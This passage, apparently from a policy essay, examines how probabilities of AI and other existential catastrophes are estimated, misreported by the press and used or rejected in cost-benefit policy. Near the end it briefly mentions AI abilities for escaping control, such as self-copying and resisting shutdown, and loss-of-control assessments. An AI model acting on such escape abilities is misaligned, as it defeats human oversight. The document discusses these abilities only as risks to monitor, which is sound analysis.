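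Rounding an estimate to the nearest order of magnitude avoids implying accuracy, but it can change the number substantially. Measured in powers of ten, the halfway point between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 is about 1 in 32, so 1 in 30 rounds to 1 in 10, while 1 in 33 rounds to 1 in 100. Ord avoids this problem by using 1 in 30 itself, although he says he usually rounds his numbers to the nearest factor of ten.

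A range shows uncertainty but leaves readers to guess which values within it are most likely. For a range of 0.1% to 10%, the ordinary midpoint is about 5%, but the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1%. The author should explain whether the ends are the most extreme values they consider possible or, for example, the limits of a 90% range.

A set of probabilities, also called an imprecise probability, suits someone who thinks the evidence does not justify any particular weights on its members. Without weights they cannot report an average, and new evidence may do little to narrow the set. Suppose the set is 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and they learn something four times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. The three probabilities rise to 0.4%, 3.9% and 31%, so the highest is still 77 times the lowest. With equal starting weights, the single estimate would rise from 3.7% to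 about 13%. Reporting the set is more honest if the weights would be arbitrary, but it gives less guidance to someone who has to act.

Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who study how intelligence analysts communicate uncertainty, propose stating confidence separately from probability. They divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the available evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much the estimate might change with new information. Someone could assign a 50% chance of heads both to a coin that has landed heads in about half of 10,000 tosses and to an untested coin that might be biased. A few dozen more tosses would hardly affect the first estimate but could greatly change the second.

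This format would have improved Ord's table. He applies the same factor-of-three caveat to asteroids, which astronomers have tracked for decades, and to engineered pandemics, for which he gives no calculation. In the interview, he said that new evidence could change his large estimates for uncertain risks the most, and a confidence column could have shown this beside each number. The format's drawback is its length, because a headline can fit "1 in 30" but not an account of the evidence.

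### What happens when others repeat the numbers

People who repeat a rough number can drop its deadline, outcome or caveat. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, agreed that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes both posts, but its opening sentence refers to the destruction of humanity "this decade".

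Shendruk quotes Hubinger correctly but then describes his estimate as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030", perhaps because of the similar wording in Coxon's post. At a constant rate, a 10% risk over ten years comes to only about 4% by the end of 2030, so the mistake more than doubles the risk his estimate implies for that period. The true difference is probably larger, because Hubinger expected the danger to come later. According to GDN Online, he called the risk from current models "low" and worried about what AI might become if it began to improve itself.

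Other reports changed different parts of the sentence. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the next decade" in its opening paragraph but "within the decade" in the summary above it. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), has no time frame.

Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, drops "more than" from Hubinger's sentence, which turns a lower limit into a point estimate. The article's summary also adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in that sentence. If there were a 50% chance of safeguards that removed all the danger, a 10% risk without them would be a 5% risk overall.

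Dario Amodei's estimate changed in meaning when Shendruk reported it. Amodei originally gave a 10% to 25% chance of something going "catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation, and in 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Neither phrase mentions extinction, but Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction and lists Amodei's 10% to 25% under that heading. If one in five of the disasters he had in mind would kill everyone, his estimate for extinction would be 2% to 5%. Scribner describes the same range as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome", which is much closer to what Amodei said.

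Ord's 1 in 6 has also been presented as a probability of extinction, in the headline of The Conversation's article and in an AI-generated abstract of the 80,000 Hours interview. The interview's introduction describes it as humanity's chance of being "extinguished" this century. But Ord said in that interview, "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk", because an AI that took control might have reasons to keep people alive. The entries in his table other than AI combine to about 9%, and some of that is for the permanent collapse of civilisation. His probability of extinction could therefore be less than half of the number in the headline.

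Hinton's estimate usually appears without his doubts about it. Axios reports that he has given a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction, but does not mention those doubts. Scribner includes them, quoting Hinton's remark to CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Hinton can consistently give a number and call it a guess, but someone who hears only the number could easily assume that he has evidence for choosing 10% over 2% or 40%.

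Inside an AI laboratory, according to Axios, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while most people hear it as they would a 10% chance of a plane crash. Some researchers may therefore say 10% when they mean only that they don't know and that the risk is not negligible. Aird reports that Stuart Armstrong, for example, gave a 50%, 40% or 33% chance of humanity not surviving AI and said that the number "fluctuates a lot". It makes little sense to calculate a yearly rate from such a number or to ask whether the risk has risen from 10% to 12%.

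## Whether such numbers can guide policy

Governments have to decide what to do about AI and engineered pathogens even if nobody can estimate the risks precisely. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction from AI should play no part in those decisions. They don't object to such forecasts as academic work, and think companies may find them helpful. Their case against using them in public policy has four premises:

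1. A government that restricts people's freedom must have reasons it can justify to the public.
2. Past events cannot supply the probability, because extinction from AI has no reference class.
3. No theory can supply it either.
4. Personal judgement cannot fill the gap, because nobody can check whose judgement to trust.

### Reasons the public can accept

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a ban on releasing AI models openly for anyone to run and modify. A ban would harm the people and companies that benefit from open models. Narayanan and Kapoor believe a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they consider an unexplained 10% estimate such a belief.

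But a government that allows a dangerous technology also relies on a controversial belief, that the risk is small enough to impose on everyone. Governments act on disputed judgements in other fields too. If most intelligence analysts saw a 5% chance of a nuclear attack next year, no sensible government would ignore them just because they hadn't used a formula. The principle is more convincing as a reason to require better evidence for a ban than for a research grant, which restricts nobody.

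### Reference classes and theories

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a perfect reference class. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses. Choosing a reference class is harder for political crises, and they consider it far harder still for extinction from AI. People have compared AI extinction with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

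*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, points out that many serious risks lack a clear reference class. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, but governments still have to judge whether a conflict might become nuclear. The reply also describes how Metaculus forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after one news outlet published an article saying that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. This example shows that a number can be useful without a perfect reference class, but those forecasters had new evidence every week and many earlier wars to learn from.

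A better objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor need a reference class themselves, because if no set of past events can support a 10% risk, past events can't show that the risk is negligible either. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will behave like a normal technology, though they give no probabilities. *AI is not normal technology* objects that they move too quickly from claiming that AI's effects arrive gradually to claiming that AI is continuous with past technologies.

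Narayanan and Kapoor accept that theory can help estimate the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Researchers can then use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. Their estimates rest on much weaker assumptions and don't address whether people would lose control of such AI.

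Engineers can estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened by analysing how each part of a system might fail. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI, partly because current assessments often rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions. The method makes assumptions easier to criticise. But nobody can run thousands of trials of an AI takeover, as engineers can with a valve, so the crucial probabilities would still come from judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor's premise about theory therefore largely holds.

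### Whose judgement, and who must prove what

Even specialists disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation about superintelligent AI that anyone might offer. They add that forecasters could have a good record and still habitually overestimate rare events, although a test limited to such events could reveal this.

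Critics of high estimates also rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and *A case for nuanced risk assessment* asks how large that increase would be. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than a number they would call techno-optimist, which puts that number near 0.015%, a judgement that nobody can certify either.

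Uncertainty makes very low estimates hard to defend. A policymaker who sees even a 5% chance that the risk is 10% must put the overall risk at 0.5% or more, over 30 times that techno-optimist figure. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* concludes that AI risk calls for urgent investigation and precautions.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who want to restrict freedom because of a high estimate have to justify that estimate and respond to concerns that it is biased upwards, while their opponents do not have to prove that the risk is low. This is a reasonable rule for deciding who must persuade whom, but it is not evidence about the size of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also still need evidence for their own claim that restrictions would increase the risk.

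They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, which is a milder conclusion than the title of their essay suggests. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they favour making society more resilient and acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in this. Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, notes that they oppose only what they consider overly aggressive AI safety laws, such as a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

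### The ordinary case for spending

Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust cost-benefit analysis of extinction, because multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss can seem to justify almost anything. This is a real danger when analysts count all future generations. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) re-examines Millett and Snyder-Beattie's laboratory model, which gives a cost of $31 to $1,600 per year of life saved. That calculation assumes that humanity will otherwise survive for a million years. If the total existential risk is 20% per century, humanity will probably not last nearly that long, and the cost rises to between $12,500 and $625,000. If the spending reduces the risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $60,000 and $3.1 million.

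Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, avoid this problem by counting mainly people who are alive today. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a 1.85% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people in the next decade. This gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in one.

They propose a package of measures that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. Most of the money is for pandemic defences, including a network to monitor rivers and wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would receive up to $10 billion.

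They assume that the package would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. US agencies value a life by what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. At $7 million per life, the low end of the range one agency uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

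Shulman and Thornley say that their estimates need not be perfectly accurate, which is true within limits. On these cautious assumptions, the package pays for itself only if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.06 percentage points. On assumptions they find more reasonable, including a cut of 0.5 points, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. But if their 1.85% risk estimate is 100 times too high, the benefit from preventing these catastrophes would be only about $300 billion, even if the package removed the whole risk.

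The listed pandemic measures can be justified without estimating the probability of extinction. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. The measures would cost about $30 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley take the current risk as about 1% a year, so the measures would need to prevent about one such pandemic in five. If the risk is 2% to 3% a year, as Madhav and colleagues estimated, preventing one in ten would be enough. This justification meets Narayanan and Kapoor's condition that a policy should help even if existential risk is negligible.

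Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments could not adopt a policy that imposed extreme burdens on living people for the sake of future generations. A policy based on what citizens would pay for their own safety would burden them much less, so it goes some way towards meeting the demand for public justification.

### How large an error a decision can survive

A simpler calculation shows why some decisions tolerate bad estimates better than others. Suppose that a catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans and that we value each life at $10 million. The total loss is $3,300 trillion, so lowering the probability by 0.1 percentage points is worth $3.3 trillion. If that reduction turns out to be 100 times too large, the measure is worth only $33 billion. The smallest reduction that justifies a cost C is

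Δp = C / (N × V),

where N is the number of people and V is the value of each life.

| Measure | Cost | Smallest worthwhile reduction | Worth it at 0.1 points? | Worth it at 0.001 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | $10 billion | 0.0003 points | Yes | Yes |
| Package like Shulman and Thornley's | $400 billion | 0.012 points | Yes | No |
| Halting a technology worth $300 billion a year for ten years | $3 trillion | 0.09 points | Barely | No |

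The research remains worthwhile after a hundredfold error if it lowers the risk by 0.001 points. A government therefore does not need to know whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 10% before funding the research. It only has to believe that the research has about a 1 in 330,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe.

A halt might lower the risk by much more than 0.1 points. A 5-point reduction would be worth $165 trillion, and the government could have overestimated the reduction by a factor of 55 before the halt became a mistake. But if the technology would bring $30 trillion of benefits, a sixfold overestimate would make the halt a mistake. People who want to halt a very valuable technology therefore need a better estimate than people who want to fund research, unless they can show that the risk is extremely high.

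How much a policy would reduce the risk is often harder to estimate than the risk itself. A legislator who is given an estimate of 10% still doesn't know whether a law would remove half of that risk or none of it. The baseline without the law is also unclear, because companies already do some safety work to make their products do what customers want. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes the effectiveness of various legal and policy measures as uncertain.

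Some economic models support drastic action. In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh describes Charles Jones's work on how much society should spend to reduce existential risk from AI. In some versions of Jones's model, spending 1% of GDP every year is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing, and the main version supports spending more than 8%. Leigh also cites a model by Growiec and Prettner in which, under some assumptions, people would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. These results follow from particular estimates of risk and benefit, so they aren't evidence that the estimates are right.

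### Choosing when the risk is a range

Suppose a technology would bring the United States $30 trillion in benefits but might kill everyone there. Safeguards would cost $1 trillion and halve the risk, and a permanent halt would remove both the risk and the benefits. The table shows the expected net benefit in trillions of dollars, using the same value for each life.

| Option | Risk of 0.01% | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 10% |
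|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 29.7 | 26.7 | −3 | −300 |
| Safeguards | 28.8 | 27.4 | 12.5 | −136 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Safeguards are the best option if the risk is between about 0.06% and 1.8%, so the government can choose without a precise estimate if it knows whether the risk is below, within or above that range. But the published estimates for AI include all three cases. Having no safeguards would be best at Fodor's 0.05%, safeguards at the superforecasters' 0.38%, and a halt at the tournament experts' 3%.

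One response is to weight each estimate of the risk and use the average. If all four estimates are weighted equally, the average is 2.8%, which favours a halt. If the 10% estimate is left out, the average of the other three is 0.37%, which favours safeguards. The choice therefore depends on whether the 10% estimate should be included.

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known chances over unknown ones. Most people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red balls out of 100 than from one with an unknown number of red balls. A strict version of this preference is to choose the option whose worst expected result is best. If the risk could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, that option is safeguards, whose worst expected result is a gain of $12.5 trillion. If the risk could also be 10%, the best option under this rule is a halt. In effect, the choice depends on the highest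 estimate of the risk, however little evidence supports it.

Ambiguity aversion can also count against efforts to prevent a catastrophe. Thorstad lists it among the possible reasons to reject spending on existential risk, since the effects of that spending are uncertain too. A person averse to ambiguity will want precautions if they focus on the unknown danger of a technology, but may prefer to spend the money on malaria if they focus on the unknown effects of the precautions.

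Another rule is to look for an option that does well across the whole range. If the risk is between 0.01% and 1%, safeguards are never much more than $0.8 trillion worse than the best option. If the range extends to 10%, no option does well, because safeguards could be disastrous and a halt could waste almost $30 trillion. The government would then need a better option, such as safeguards that become stricter if warning signs appear.

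The dollar figures become less reliable as the risk rises. The value placed on each life is estimated from people's choices about small risks, and applying that value to a 10% risk implies that the average person would pay $1 million to remove the risk. Few people have that much money, so the last column of the table probably exaggerates the case for a halt.

### Thresholds and warning signs

A risk threshold forbids an activity if its estimated risk exceeds a fixed limit. It is simple and treats companies equally, but it needs an agreed way to produce the estimate. With a limit of 0.1%, AI would be allowed under Fodor's estimate but forbidden under the superforecasters'. A company that could choose its own assessor would have an incentive to choose an optimistic one.

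Governments can instead set limits on things people can observe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tracking abilities that an AI would need to escape control, such as copying itself or resisting shutdown. A government could decide in advance that a model with one of these abilities must pass stricter tests before release. Someone would still have to judge how dangerous the ability was, but testers could check whether a model had it.

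Probabilities can help people plan these responses. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* describes two hypothetical people, one who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both would become more concerned if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The first sees a 1% chance of such an attack and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. But these numbers are inconsistent, since 1% of one in a thousand is already one in 100,000, ten times that person's starting estimate. This mistake supports the essay's case for using numbers, because it would have been very hard to notice in a sentence about being "more concerned".

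### What official assessments do

Official assessments mostly avoid giving a probability. In 2022 the US Congress ordered a review of catastrophic risks, and the research organisation RAND carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security. In the resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) give frequencies for natural hazards, such as one asteroid impact with global effects about every 10 million years. But they call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and find little evidence for assessing the risk of a pandemic from a laboratory accident or an engineered pathogen.

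Willis and colleagues do not focus on probabilities, for two reasons. First, the evidence for many of these risks is so sparse that they would have little confidence in an estimate from any source, including structured expert elicitation. Second, the risks arise in such different ways that comparing them mainly by probability would hide more than it revealed. They instead describe how each catastrophe could unfold, which steps people understand, and where someone could intervene. Governments can test their plans against these scenarios and revise them as they learn more.

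This approach is useful for designing a plan, but less useful for deciding how much to spend on each risk. A government with $10 billion to divide between AI and pandemics still has to judge where the money would do more good. Willis and colleagues also warn that low confidence in an estimate does not mean that the probability is low.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a similar approach to loss of control. It reports that expert opinion on the likelihood varies greatly, and describes three conditions that would make such an event possible: AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives them the opportunity. It calls the risk's likelihood, nature and timing "unusually ambiguous" but says that managing it could still require substantial preparation. Experts can use new evidence to reassess any of these conditions without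 agreeing on an overall probability. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, five months after the report appeared, was evidence about all three.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates how plausible the evidence makes loss of control instead of estimating its probability. It rates the plausibility as only weak, but explains that this is because methods for testing AI are immature and doesn't show that the risk is low. Readers could still take the rating to mean low risk, so a verbal rating can mislead people as easily as a number can.

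Lawmakers have also acted without an estimate. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that a California law, Senate Bill 53, includes loss of control among the incidents that developers of advanced AI must identify and report. A bill from two US senators would go further and require the Department of Energy to evaluate how likely such scenarios are. The California requirement does not depend on a probability estimate, and the resulting reports could eventually provide better evidence for one.

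Leigh's May 2026 lecture is an exception because it uses Ord's estimates and the survey of AI researchers directly. Leigh acknowledges that it may be impossible to specify the probabilities as an insurer would, but argues that abandoning cost-benefit analysis would remove a disciplined way to consider the scale of the loss. He warns that official estimates may be too low, but gives less attention to the possibility that they are too high, for which Narayanan and Kapoor offer several reasons.

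Leigh also makes the common mistake of presenting Ord's 1 in 6 as the chance of extinction. This does little harm in the lecture, which asks economists to pay more attention to these risks and does not advocate a single policy. The mistake would matter much more if a treasury used the number to calculate how many deaths a halt to AI development would prevent.
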